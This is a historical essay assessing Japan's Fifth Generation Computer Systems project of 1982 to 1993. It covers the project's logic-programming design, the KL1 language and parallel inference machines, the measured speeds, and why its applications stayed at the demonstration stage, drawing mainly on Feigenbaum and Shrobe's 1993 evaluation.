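# Feigenbaum and Shrobe's 1993 Evaluation of Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project

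## The project's goals and Feigenbaum's 1983 warning

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project was a Japanese national research programme that ran from 1982 to 1993. Its subject was "knowledge information processing", the project's term for computing that draws inferences from stored knowledge, roughly what others called applied artificial intelligence. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched and funded the project, and a central laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), carried it out.

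In July 1993, a few months after the main project closed, the American AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe published *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, a 13-page paper in the journal *Future Generation Computer Systems* that assessed what ICOT had built and what had come of it. They reported in the abstract that the machines had reached the planned range of speed and that the parallel programming system was excellent, but that the applications had stayed at the demonstration stage and the Japanese computer manufacturers had become disenchanted. Ten years earlier, Feigenbaum had co-written a book warning that the project could cause America to lose its lead in computing.

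### From study committee to laboratory

Engineers in the early 1980s counted computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then denser chips. The fifth generation was meant to differ in its basic design. Every earlier generation had followed the von Neumann scheme, in which a processor carries out stored instructions one after another, and MITI wanted to know what might replace it.

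It gave the question to the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body with government and industry backing. In 1979 JIPDEC set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, with members from universities, government laboratories and companies such as Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) relayed the Japanese account of what followed to American readers, much of it from Koichi Furukawa, who had sat on the task group that drew up the plan. Roughly a hundred people held well over a hundred meetings before the end of 1981. They believed Japanese computing had caught up with foreign technology, so a national project could now take risks on original work.

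The committee presented its plan at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Feigenbaum gave one of the invited lectures, which is listed in the contents of Moto-oka's conference proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (1981). ICOT dates its founding to April 1982.

ICOT's researchers were young engineers on loan from its member manufacturers. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, an outside assessment from the end of the project, gives the usual assignment as three years and lists the experience the engineers took back to their companies among the benefits to Japanese industry. But according to Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, many researchers in the final stage had been at ICOT for four or five years, and the laboratory had to let them go. In fiscal 1991 ICOT had 90 people, and another 500 worked on the project at subcontracted companies.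 The figure of about 100 young engineers often given for the project therefore seems to describe the laboratory alone.

The committee planned a ten-year project in three stages: three years on basic technologies, four on subsystems, and three on a complete prototype. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT drew up detailed plans for each stage only at the end of the previous one, and the budget was to depend on results. Halfway through the last stage, the planners extended the project to eleven years, adding fiscal 1992 to evaluate and improve the whole system. A two-year follow-on project then moved the software from ICOT's special machines to ordinary Unix computers.

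Published totals for the project's cost differ because they cover different years. Kahaner relayed Furukawa's figures of about ¥8 billion for the initial stage, ¥22 billion for the intermediate stage, ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and ¥3.6 billion for 1992, a total of about ¥54 billion, all from MITI. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the more exact figure of ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, for 1982 to 1992. Uchida put the cost of the follow-on project at ¥1.3 billion in each of its two years. Adding that ¥2.6 billion to Ishikawa's figure gives ¥56.75 billion, which accounts for the "little less than ¥57 billion" that encyclopedia entries such as Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer* report for 1982 to 1994.

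### Why logic programming

A conventional program is a list of commands. A logic program is a set of statements about what is true, and the computer runs it by trying to prove something from them. In Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, a complete program can be two lines long:

```
human(socrates).
mortal(X) :- human(X).
```

The first line states the fact that Socrates is human, and the second states the rule that X is mortal if X is human. When a user asks whether `mortal(socrates)` holds, the machine looks for a statement whose conclusion matches the question, finds the rule, and substitutes Socrates for X. It then has to prove `human(socrates)`, which the first line states, so it answers yes.

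The project also measured computer speed in syllogisms like this one. The committee's plan, JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981), defined one LIPS (logical inference per second) as one syllogistic inference per second. The committee estimated that computers of the day needed 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions for each inference and ran at about 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS.

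Logic programming is appealing for AI because one notation can hold both data and expertise. A fact such as `human(socrates)` looks like a row in a database table, and a rule looks like what a specialist might say when asked how they make a judgement. Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, one of the founders of the field, made this case as the project began. Kowalski (1982), in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, credited the Japanese planners with seeing what logic programming could contribute to databases and software specification as well as to AI, and with intending to exploit its potential for parallel computers.

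A logic program can in principle make use of a machine with a thousand processors, because the programmer states what follows from what and leaves the order of work open. For example, if a rule grants a benefit to anyone who is resident and unemployed, one processor can check residence while another checks employment. Where several rules lead to the same conclusion, different processors can try different rules. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes the whole project as joining knowledge processing to parallel processing through logic programming.

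Conditions often share an unknown, which makes them harder to check in parallel. If the question is who qualifies, two processors working separately can find two different people, and the system must then reconcile their answers. Prolog avoided this problem by working through its statements in a fixed order, but that gave up most of the parallelism. Kahaner reported that Furukawa later called this lack of concurrency a serious problem inherent in the language. ICOT eventually designed its own parallel logic language, KL1. In 1982, the project was therefore relying on a link between AI and parallel machines that nobody had yet shown would work.

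The committee's plan had also left open more options than ICOT eventually pursued. It already placed a logic programming language at the boundary between software and hardware, but it listed six kinds of machine for study. These included an improved von Neumann computer and the dataflow machine, in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive.

### What the planners promised in 1981

JIPDEC's report covers 26 research themes, and its promises vary widely in kind. Some are numerical targets that an outsider could check ten years later. The most important of these are listed below.

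| Aim | Final target in the 1981 plan |
|---|---|
| Inference speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS |
| Parallel machine | A dataflow machine with 1,000 to 10,000 processors and 1 to 10 gigabytes of memory |
| Knowledge bases | A core database machine holding 100 to 1,000 gigabytes; retrieval of the knowledge needed for an inference within several seconds |
| Machine translation | Several languages; 100,000 words; 90% accuracy, with people handling the rest; at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
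| Question answering | Prototypes for various professional fields; at least 5,000 words and 10,000 inference rules |
| Speech | A dictation machine and a conversation system, each handling about 10,000 words; identification of several hundred speakers |
| Pictures | About 100,000 stored images, with retrieval in a tenth of a second on average |
| Game playing | Go at the level of a grade 1 amateur |
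| Completion | Prototypes of the system in 1990 |

The speed target was between a thousand and a hundred thousand times the speed of 1981 machines. The committee defined it as a maximum performance and named no program on which to measure it, which left some latitude in testing. The target is also somewhat hard to reconcile with another number in the plan. By the committee's conversion, 100 million LIPS corresponds to between 10 and 100 billion ordinary instructions per second, while the target for the large dataflow machine was 1 to 10 billion. The two ranges meet only at 10 billion, unless the new hardware could make an inference in far fewer steps than a conventional computer, which was presumably the reason for building it.

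The language and speech targets look just as firm, but meeting them depended on discoveries about language that nobody had made. Engineers could not build a system that understood spoken questions and conversed naturally just by adding processors. The committee partly acknowledged this in its report, noting that research on language understanding had not advanced beyond small vocabularies and narrow subjects, but it blamed this mostly on computers that were too slow and had the wrong design. If that diagnosis was right, faster inference machines would open the way to the applications, but if it was wrong, ICOT could meet the target in the first line of the table and still miss those for translation and speech.

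None of the application targets specifies a number of customers or a date for commercial release. The report instead discusses practical use among its visions. The committee expected fifth generation computers to be widely used in every area of social activity in the 1990s, raising productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services, saving energy, and helping Japan care for an ageing population. One passage suggests that agriculture and fisheries might change enough to make the country fully self-sufficient in food. Nobody could grade a ten-year research project against hopes this large, and it would be a bit unfair to try. The expectation of wide use is the exception, since one can at least check whether anyone outside the laboratory adopted the results.

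The committee's hopes for Japan's standing were just as broad, though they mattered more to how foreigners received the plan. The committee argued that Japan should stop playing catch-up and aim for leadership and creativity in research, which would give the country bargaining power and let it fulfil its duty as an economic power. JIPDEC (1982) repeated these aims in a summary published that March, just before ICOT opened. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who worked on parallel logic languages, saw similar aims in the project. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) quoted his own description from ten years before, which said that the project was to produce integrated hardware and software for the main applications of the next decade, and to raise Japan's prestige by refuting the charge that the country only exploited imported knowledge. The project therefore aimed to do original research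 and share the results internationally. This part of the plan set no numerical targets, but publications, foreign collaborators and free distribution of software would all count as evidence of success.

### The book and its forecasts

Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist who had led much of the early work on expert systems, programs that apply rules and facts taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. The book introduced many Americans to the project and presented it as an economic strategy as much as a research programme.

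The two authors based part of their case on the planners' own words. In a text that Creative Computing (1984) printed under the book's title, they quote JIPDEC's remark about bargaining power and another that a national computer project would probably influence research and development in other industries. They conclude that if the Japanese succeed, "they will acquire leverage over all kinds of industries, at home and abroad."

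That reading goes further than JIPDEC's report does. The report's sentence about other industries follows a passage on finding a research system suited to leadership, and it concerns how those industries would organise their research. The committee hoped to set an example. The report explicitly mentions bargaining power, so Feigenbaum and McCorduck did not invent that ambition, but they inferred leverage over whole industries from a passage about a new way of organising research.

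John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book for the magazine *Reason* that year. According to his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, the book's two main points were that knowledge engineering (the craft of building expert systems) would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America would be in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete. He also reported that Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected the Japanese project to meet its goals in substantial part.

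The forecasts about knowledge engineering and Japanese success are unconditional, so by 1993 one could begin to judge whether they had come true. The warning about America applies only if the Japanese succeed and the Americans fail to respond, and the leverage over other industries also depends on Japanese success. These conditions make the warning much harder to refute than the forecasts. If Japan fell short, the first condition was never met. If America organised a response and kept its lead, Feigenbaum and McCorduck could say that the response had worked.

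In response, they urged a national plan for knowledge technology, with a national laboratory as one option. In the years after the Tokyo conference, Western governments and companies set up their own programmes, including the Strategic Computing Initiative and the industry consortium MCC in the United States, the Alvey Programme in Britain and ESPRIT in the European Community.

McCarthy accepted that knowledge engineering would grow in importance but doubted the timetable. He argued that many of the goals needed fundamental scientific advances, which nobody can schedule. He thought that building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would very likely succeed. He was less confident about shifting the centre of computing to the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years, because the planners had not clearly defined the level of intelligence they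 wanted or the applications.

This criticism is somewhat harsh on the applications, since JIPDEC's tables gave vocabulary sizes and accuracy rates. But those were targets for how large a system should be and how often it should be right, and they left open how anyone would give a machine the ordinary background knowledge that translation or conversation requires. McCarthy's field was common-sense reasoning, so he had a stake in the point. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on the problem and was told that no one was. He doubted that engineers on loan from computer companies for three years were the right people to solve it.

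He was also wary of the American remedy. He thought an effort modelled on the Apollo programme would be a mistake because Apollo had started from a fairly complete plan and had not depended on new scientific discoveries. He preferred to fund proposals that researchers came up with themselves.

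## Measured speed and the systems ICOT built

McCarthy had expected parallel machines for logic programming to be the achievable part of the plan, and he was right. Feigenbaum and Shrobe praised the parallel programming system KL1. They placed the speed of ICOT's hardware and software together, 150 million LIPS, within the planned range of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. That speed is one and a half times the minimum and 15% of the maximum. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* treats the minimum as the project's main concrete target and counts reaching it as an outstanding accomplishment.

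The planning committee had put the speed of 1981 computers at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, so 150 million LIPS was 1,500 to 15,000 times as fast. How much credit ICOT deserves depends on what a LIPS figure counts and on how much everyone else's computers sped up over the same ten years.

### What a LIPS figure counts

When a logic program runs, the machine keeps a list of statements it still has to prove. In each step, called a logical inference, it takes a statement from the list and finds a fact or rule whose conclusion matches. Engineers counted these steps on a standard test program that reverses a list of 30 items in 496 inferences, according to *1983–1993*, a survey of ten years of Prolog systems (Van Roy, 1993).

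The program does this in a deliberately inefficient way. It removes the first item, reverses the rest of the list, and then goes through the result to its end to attach the removed item. Reversing takes 31 steps and attaching the items takes 465, for a total of 496, so a machine that finishes in a thousandth of a second scores 496,000 LIPS.

Van Roy considered LIPS unreliable and left it out of the survey's tables, because one step may involve a single comparison and another a great deal of matching or arithmetic. Designers had also tuned their systems to this program. But the survey does report that the program took 53.7 milliseconds on DEC-10 Prolog, or about 9,200 LIPS. That system dated from 1977 and was the fastest available for many years. The lower end of the committee's estimate was therefore about right for the best Prolog of the day, and the upper end looks high.

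ICOT also may not have counted inferences the way the committee intended. The committee's unit was the syllogism, so proving that Socrates is mortal would count as one inference, but the later convention counts it as two, one for the rule and one for the fact. The Swedish logic programming researcher Sten-Åke Tärnlund had a similar reservation when he assessed the project in 1992. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, he put the speed of the parallel machines at about 100 million LIPS and added that these might not quite be the original LIPS, though he still thought the project had more than reached its target.

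### From PSI to PIM

ICOT started with single-processor machines, partly because its researchers needed something to write Prolog programs on. The first Personal Sequential Inference machine, PSI-I, was running by December 1983. According to Van Roy, its main advantage was its 80 megabytes of memory, a huge amount at the time, rather than its speed. PSI-II followed in December 1986 and was three to four times as fast. PSI-III, from late 1990, was two to three times as fast as PSI-II. Mitsubishi and Oki together made more than 800 machines across the three models. Mitsubishi sold them in Japan, but most of the PSI-IIs went to ICOT.

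The engineers then joined PSI processors together. For the Multi-PSI, the prototype parallel machine, they reused the existing processor and had to develop only a network controller from scratch. The final Parallel Inference Machines (PIM) came in five models, which *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* describes:

| Model | Maximum processors | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of eight, each cluster sharing a memory |
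| PIM/m | 256 | A grid of single processors, each with its own memory |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of eight, each cluster sharing a memory |
| PIM/k | 16 | One cluster, for research on memory caches |
| PIM/i | 16 | Two clusters of eight, for research on cluster design |

These add up to 1,056, which presumably explains why ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* mentions about 1,000 processors "in total". According to Kahaner, the plan had called for a single prototype of that size. ICOT instead built five machines with different networks and instruction sets, and the largest had about half that many processors.

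Feigenbaum and Shrobe's abstract does not name the machine that reached 150 million LIPS, and other published figures do not settle which it was. Machida, Ando and colleagues (1993), in *A VLSI chip set for a large-scale parallel inference machine*, gave PIM/m a peak of 128 million LIPS, or 500,000 for each of its 256 processors. ICOT's *Parallel Inference System* gives 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for a single processor of PIM/m or PIM/p, and about 250 million for a full PIM/p. A speed of 150 million is about 586,000 per processor on a machine with 256 processors and 293,000 on one with 512. PIM/m is a plausible candidate, particularly as Tärnlund saw it used for demonstrations, but it would have had to exceed the peak its designers gave. A PIM/p running well below the speed ICOT expected would fit about as well.

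The figure for the full PIM/p appears to be one processor's speed multiplied by 512, and the peak for PIM/m seems to have been calculated the same way. Such totals hold only while no processor has to wait for another. They are also for a very simple task, joining two lists. In *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, a later study from inside ICOT, Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) got quite different results from the same systems using a different test program.

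ICOT equated PIM/p's 250 million steps per second with 3.6 billion instructions per second, or about 14 instructions per step, far fewer than the committee had assumed. This ratio resolves the mismatch between the plan's targets for inferences and for ordinary instructions, because a single machine could meet both.

### How KL1 shares out the work

KL1 avoids the conflicting answers that made Prolog hard to run in parallel by making every choice final. Its core is a language called Guarded Horn Clauses, which Kazunori Ueda designed at ICOT after studying earlier work by Keith Clark, Steve Gregory and Ehud Shapiro. A rule in this style has an extra part, the guard, in front of a vertical bar:

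```
larger(X, Y, Z) :- X >= Y | Z = X.
larger(X, Y, Z) :- X <  Y | Z = Y.
```

Suppose the program needs the larger of 5 and 3. The machine tests the guards of both rules, finds that the first guard holds, commits to that rule and discards the other. It sets Z to 5, and that value doesn't change afterwards. If another processor is still working out X, the call waits until the value arrives. Only one processor supplies each value, so any number of others can read it without having to reconcile different versions. Once the machine has committed to a rule, it can run all the tasks after the bar at the same time.

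KL1 lacks Prolog's automatic search. If a Prolog program is searching for someone who is both resident and unemployed, it picks a resident, and if that person has a job, it goes back and tries the next one. A KL1 program that has committed to the first resident cannot go back. The programmer must write the search explicitly, for example by listing all the residents and starting a separate check on each. When several guards hold at once, the machine may choose any of them, so a failure to find an answer no longer means that none exists.

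That is a considerable loss for a project built on computing by proof. Tärnlund observed that such languages depart from the declarative idea of logic programming, in which a program is purely a statement of what is true, although he thought their solutions could be restated in logic. Furukawa, in the summary Kahaner relayed, called Ueda's language the most important achievement for the project's success. Both views seem right, since ICOT found the link between logic and parallel machines that it had been counting on in 1982 but had to weaken the logic to get it.

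There is good evidence that KL1 worked as a practical tool. ICOT wrote an entire operating system, PIMOS, in it, and by the time of the final demonstrations its researchers had been developing parallel software on PIMOS for more than four years. KL1 ran on all five PIM models. It also separated a program's meaning from the assignment of work to processors, so a programmer could move work between processors without changing the answer. Within a cluster, the system balanced the load automatically, as Kumon and Hatazawa explain. PIM/m had only one processor in each cluster, so its programmers did not benefit from this.

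Mark Stickel, an American specialist in automated theorem proving, assessed ICOT's work in June 1992. In *Report on ICOT* (1992), he called KL1 elegant and a major accomplishment, and particularly praised how easily programmers could avoid synchronisation errors, which arise when one part of a parallel program reads a value before another part has produced it. Stickel and Tärnlund both worked in fields close to ICOT's and were likely to be sympathetic. Feigenbaum's background was in expert systems, so his and Shrobe's praise of KL1 is somewhat stronger evidence of its merit.

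ICOT reported that its parallel applications ran several dozen to hundreds of times faster than on one processor. On a machine with 256 processors, a fiftyfold speedup means that waiting and coordination used about four fifths of the capacity, while a two-hundredfold speedup is close to ideal.

### An open problem in three hours

Stickel's report gives the most concrete example of a use for the speed. MGTP, ICOT's Model Generation Theorem Prover, reasons forward from known facts. When a rule allows several conclusions, it splits the problem into cases and continues until every case ends in a contradiction or one yields a consistent model. Different processors can work on different cases, which compensates for KL1's lack of automatic search.

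MGTP had solved open problems, and Stickel noted that very few theorem provers had ever done so. One problem took 3 hours on a PIM with 256 processors. He wrote that a single processor of the same power would have needed a month, and he considered this a difference in kind because few researchers would start a calculation that long.

Three hours on 256 processors is 768 processor-hours, or 32 days. The one-month figure therefore looks like a calculation that assumes the processors lost no time to coordination. If they had spent a fifth of their time on it, one processor could have finished in about 26 days. This hardly affects Stickel's point, because 26 days is also too long to wait.

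The example is still a single, early problem in a field where the work divides unusually well. Stickel remarked that ICOT had only recently completed the PIMs, so there had been little opportunity to experiment with or evaluate them. The journal issue that carried Feigenbaum and Shrobe's paper a year later also had papers by Henri Bal on KL1 and the inference machine, Evan Tick on ICOT's parallel processing research, and Stickel on the theorem provers, according to dblp's *Future Generation Computer Systems, Volume 9*.

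### What an ordinary workstation could do

Stickel compared 256 ICOT processors with a single ICOT processor. A customer would have compared them with a commercial workstation, against which the hardware looks much weaker. Van Roy's survey gives the speeds of a range of systems relative to DEC-10 Prolog. The table below converts the list-reversal results into LIPS and adds the average over five small test programs.

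| Prolog system | Machine | List reversal (LIPS) | Average of five programs (DEC-10 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC-10 Prolog | DEC-10, 1977 | 9,200 | 1 |
| Quintus 2.0 | Sun 3/60 workstation | 100,000 | 4 |
| ICOT's ESP | PSI-II, 1986 | 380,000 | 16 |
| SICStus 2.1 | SPARCstation 1+ | 360,000 | 17 |
| Aquarius | SPARCstation 1+ | 1.1 million | 29 |
| Parma | MIPS R3230 | 3.0 million | 140 |

By late 1991, when SICStus 2.1 came out, an ordinary Sun workstation with widely used software had caught up with the PSI-II. Better compilers made the same workstation faster still, and Parma, a research system, ran nearly nine times as fast as the PSI-II on average. The PSI-III, whose processor ICOT used in PIM/m, would score between 32 and 48 in the last column if it was two to three times as fast as the PSI-II.

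ICOT's 150 million LIPS is 1,500 times the speed of a 100,000-LIPS workstation such as the Sun 3/60. It is about 50 times the speed of the MIPS machine running Parma, but ICOT's computer had at least 256 processors. Stickel's theorem might have taken a week or two on the MIPS machine instead of a month, if the average in the table also held for theorem proving.

Van Roy warned that results on such small programs indicate only trends, and that Parma and Aquarius slowed down on large programs unless someone tuned them. The comparison is also a little unfair to ICOT, because a KL1 machine must keep checking whether its inputs have arrived, and Prolog on a workstation does not. Even with generous allowances for both problems, a single PIM processor was no faster than a good commercial one, and probably slower.

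The reason lies largely in software. In 1983 David Warren, who had written the DEC-10 compiler, published a method for translating Prolog into a small set of simple instructions. ICOT adopted it for PSI-II and PSI-III, but so did nearly everyone else. Later compilers improved on it by analysing the whole program and removing unnecessary work. Special circuits added comparatively little. Van Roy reports that hardware support for Prolog made a European machine, the KCM, 1.6 times as fast and a Berkeley processor 1.7 times as fast. Commercial chip makers could match such gains with their next model, and interest in building Prolog machines for their own sake faded after 1990. Tick, who had worked at ICOT in the late 1980s, acknowledged in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that trying to leapfrog microprocessors that improved every year could be called naive.

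These measurements do not include prices, so they cannot show whether 256 special processors were worth buying. But they make it doubtful that ICOT needed to design its own processors. Tärnlund thought that doing so was justifiable for a country so strong in hardware, but he also believed that ICOT could have obtained several of its results with commercially available equipment, which would have let other laboratories repeat them.

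ICOT itself moved in that direction with KLIC, the Unix version of KL1. Kumon and Hatazawa compared KLIC with the PIMs and found that when a KLIC program ran on several machines, its speed depended entirely on PVM, the general-purpose software that carried messages between them. The PIMs used a dedicated network for this. By then, commercial processors could replace ICOT's fairly easily, but fast communication between hundreds of processors was harder to buy.

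## Applications, customers and the goals left unmet

Feigenbaum and Shrobe were much less impressed by what ICOT ran on these machines. They wrote in their abstract that the applications existed "in demonstration form only (not deployed)". They said the manufacturers were disenchanted because ICOT had not produced a stream of applications that computer customers found effective and had used a single language outside the mainstream, Prolog.

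Each step of that explanation needs checking. A program can stay in the laboratory because it is not useful, because nobody outside owns a machine that runs it, or because the project ends too soon. The last step could also have cause and effect reversed. The manufacturers would have had to turn ICOT's prototypes into products, so if they lost interest early, that would help explain why no products appeared.

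### The demonstrations of June 1992

ICOT presented its results at a conference in Tokyo in June 1992. *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992) lists 22 exhibits. Two introduced the project and its machines, and the other 20 were programs. Seven of the programs were for designing electronic circuits. Six had the word "experimental" in their titles.

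*A Parallel Legal Reasoning System* describes one of the programs, HELIC-II, and the case used to demonstrate it to visitors. In the case, Mary, who is very poor, abandons her four-month-old son Tom on the street in winter. Bill finds him and starts driving to the police station, but has an accident that injures Tom. Bill thinks Tom is dead and leaves him on the street, and Tom freezes to death.

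Under the law on manslaughter by negligence, one person's negligent act must cause another person's death. A program can read the act and the death from the facts of a case, but those facts don't specify whether the act was negligent. Lawyers often settle such questions by looking at earlier cases, and a separate component of HELIC-II did the same. It found a case in which Jane had deserted Ken, who had fainted, without checking his condition, and someone had argued that this was negligent. It matched Ken's faint to Tom's injury in the new case, and Jane to Bill, and concluded that a court should find Bill negligent too. A component based on the theorem prover MGTP could then apply the statute. The program ran more than 50 times as fast on 64 processors of the Multi-PSI as on one.

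For a lawyer, the program's speed was probably a smaller problem than the preparation it required. Someone first had to write the facts and all the old cases in a formal notation, which meant making some of the legal judgements by hand. The program's developers, Nitta, Shibasaki and colleagues, also observed in *A Legal Reasoning System* (1994) that most programs in the field only generated arguments, while lawyers also need value judgement and a strategy for debate. Their new version could simulate a debate between plaintiff and defendant. It no longer needed the special machine, ran on ordinary Unix computers and had a manual in English, but these changes were not enough to turn a demonstration into a product. ICOT still called it "an experimental software tool" in its catalogue entry, *Legal reasoning system*.

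The protein program had clearer potential users. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. To find the stretches that evolution has preserved, which often have an important function, they line up the strings of related proteins, inserting gaps so that similar letters fall in the same column. According to *Protein Sequence Analysis Program*, biologists knew more than 20,000 sequences but only about 300 protein structures, and existing software aligned sequences so poorly that biologists fairly often aligned them by hand.

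ICOT's program started from a rough alignment of the sequences and improved it in rounds. In each round it split the sequences into two groups, held the alignment within each group fixed, and calculated the best way to fit the groups together. The existing Berger-Munson algorithm chose the split at random. ICOT's version tried many splits at once on different processors and kept the best result for the next round.

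There are about 2.1 million ways to divide 22 sequences into two groups, so the developers considered only divisions in which the smaller group had one or two members. There are 22 divisions with one member in the smaller group and 231 with two. Each division had its own processor, which took 253 of the 256 processors in PIM/m, and one more managed them. With 23 sequences the same scheme would have needed 277, so the developers apparently chose the largest problem that fitted their machine. A larger problem would still have run, but some processors would have had to work through several divisions in turn.

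The program found several preserved patterns, including a well-known one at a site that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. This was a real result on a task that biologists cared about. But the sequences in the example from ICOT's catalogue entry, *Multiple Sequence Alignment by Parallel Iterative Aligner*, had only 80 amino acids each, while proteins average about 200. The same entry lists PIM/m as the only machine that could run the program, and its manual was in Japanese. The calculation also hardly depended on logic programming. It mostly added up scores in tables, and a programmer could have written it in C for any parallel computer. ICOT partly did this in *Multiple Sequence Alignment by Parallel Iterative Improvement Method (KLIC version)*, which used KL1 for the parallel control and combined it with modules in C.

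Circuit design was the area closest to the manufacturers' own business. *co-LODEX* describes a program that took limits on a circuit's area and speed and produced a list of standard components and their connections. It divided the circuit among several design agents, each responsible for one part. Each agent sent the others its design or, if it failed, the reason, so that they could avoid combinations bound to break a limit. The program could find the smallest or fastest possible circuit by repeatedly tightening a limit until no design could meet it.

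According to *Outline of Demonstration*, visitors saw a replay based on the log of an earlier run, then a live run on a large circuit, so the program worked on at least that example. But ICOT's catalogue entry for the program, *A Cooperative Logic Design Expert System*, described it as experimental, listed only the PIM and Multi-PSI as suitable machines, and put "None" under documents. An engineer at a chip factory who wanted to try it would have needed one of ICOT's parallel machines and probably would have had to talk to the people who wrote the program.

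### Why the programs stayed in the laboratory

Feigenbaum and Shrobe were right that ICOT had not deployed its applications, and reviewers who admired the project agreed. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project an outstanding success but put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". He thought economic impact was the wrong test for basic research. Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning who had followed the project with open sympathy since before it began, had no reason to understate its commercial results.

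Lack of time is part of the explanation, as Bibel estimated that ICOT wrote its KL1 software in about two and a half years. Shapiro also blamed the schedule, but he gave more weight to the "artificial setup" in which ICOT developed its applications. He believed that people who need an application should build it where they need it, so he proposed grants of about ¥10 million a year for outside research groups. Fifty grants would have cost ¥500 million a year, less than 1% of what MITI had spent on the project. He expected a much higher return from them than from an application team inside ICOT.

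Shapiro's explanation fits the legal program well, since no lawyers seem to have been waiting to use it. It fits the circuit programs less well, because ICOT's engineers were on loan from computer manufacturers and could have taken a useful design tool back with them.

A more serious problem for such tools was that they offered no clear advantage over what already existed, so customers had little reason to buy a new kind of computer, even one that worked well. Alain Michard of INRIA, the French national computing institute, came to the conference from outside the field. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992), he called the demonstrations high in quality but said that other laboratories had done similar work on more traditional computers. He thought ICOT had shown that its system was usable, but not what it added.

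The language made the decision harder still. Feigenbaum and Shrobe named Prolog in their abstract, but ICOT had written its parallel applications in KL1, which was even further from the mainstream. Programmers could buy a Prolog system for a Sun workstation, whereas KL1 ran only on ICOT's machines until the Unix version appeared. Stickel pointed out that ICOT's software would be more useful if programmers could combine KL1 with procedures in other languages, because they wouldn't have to rewrite existing code. For a company with years of existing software, the work of rewriting it could easily outweigh the gain from faster inference.

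It is hard to divide the blame between the language and the hardware, because customers could not have one without the other. Tick reported that most foreign reviewers cited the lack of commercially competitive hardware when summing up the project's failures. The follow-on project offered a partial test by moving KL1 to Unix. By December 1994, ICOT counted more than 2,100 people who had copied its free software, and dozens of universities were using the Unix version to teach parallel programming. So there was some demand for the language once it no longer required a special machine. But these users appear to have been students and researchers, and the figures include no paying customers.

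### Expert systems in Japanese companies

Feigenbaum and Shrobe also had evidence from outside ICOT. In March 1992 both were in Japan with a panel from the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center (JTEC), an American body that assessed Japanese research. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993) based its findings on visits to 19 sites and on other contacts before and after the trip. The National Science Foundation and the Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored the study. JTEC sent a draft to the host organisations for review, which would have helped to correct mistakes but may also have softened some criticism.

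The JTEC report came out in May 1993, two months before the journal paper. Feigenbaum and Shrobe do not mention it in their abstract, but they very probably drew on the same work. The report's conclusions include a separate section on ICOT's progress, and both publications use the unusual abbreviation "JCMs" for the Japanese computer manufacturers. The site visits took place three months before the Tokyo conference, so Feigenbaum and Shrobe must have had another source for the final demonstrations.

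The panel mainly studied expert systems, and it found that Japanese industry was doing well with them. When Feigenbaum presented the results in San Francisco in February 1994, he described Sekisui Heim, a company that makes modular houses. According to Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S.*, Sekisui learned about expert systems in 1984, bought a majority share in a small AI company and invested about $3.5 million in using the technology to make its manufacturing more efficient. The company estimated that this was saving it about $8 million a year.

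At that rate the investment would pay for itself in a little over five months. But the saving is the company's own estimate, and the $3.5 million may not include the price of the AI company. Feigenbaum chose the case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of what a typical company earned from expert systems.

The panel found that the United States still led in basic research on expert systems, while Japan had taken the lead in the quality of applied research. Relative to the size of each economy, Japanese applications matched American ones in number and quality, and their number was growing faster. Japan was also ahead in connecting expert systems with other software. Feigenbaum partly credited large manufacturers such as Hitachi and Fujitsu, which provided software and technical support, whereas American customers mostly had to rely on small software companies.

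These findings make it very hard to blame ICOT's lack of customers on a lack of Japanese interest in AI. Companies were buying programs that reasoned with expert knowledge, and they did not need parallel inference machines to benefit from them. Sekisui, for example, started two years before even the PSI-II was ready. ICOT's language, KL1, was a handicap partly because Japanese companies were particularly good at fitting expert systems into their existing software, which was especially difficult to do with KL1 programs.

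But the comparison with expert systems is not quite fair to ICOT as a research laboratory. Expert systems of the 1980s applied a known technique to narrow problems, while ICOT was looking for ways to handle problems that overwhelmed existing machines. Sekisui's savings do not rule out that biologists could have used a cheap, well-documented version of the protein program. ICOT may also deserve a little credit for the success of expert systems, since Michard thought the project had given AI credibility with companies and policymakers who had considered it a research toy. The JTEC panel's comparison of Japan with America cannot isolate this effect, because the project had caused a stir in America too.

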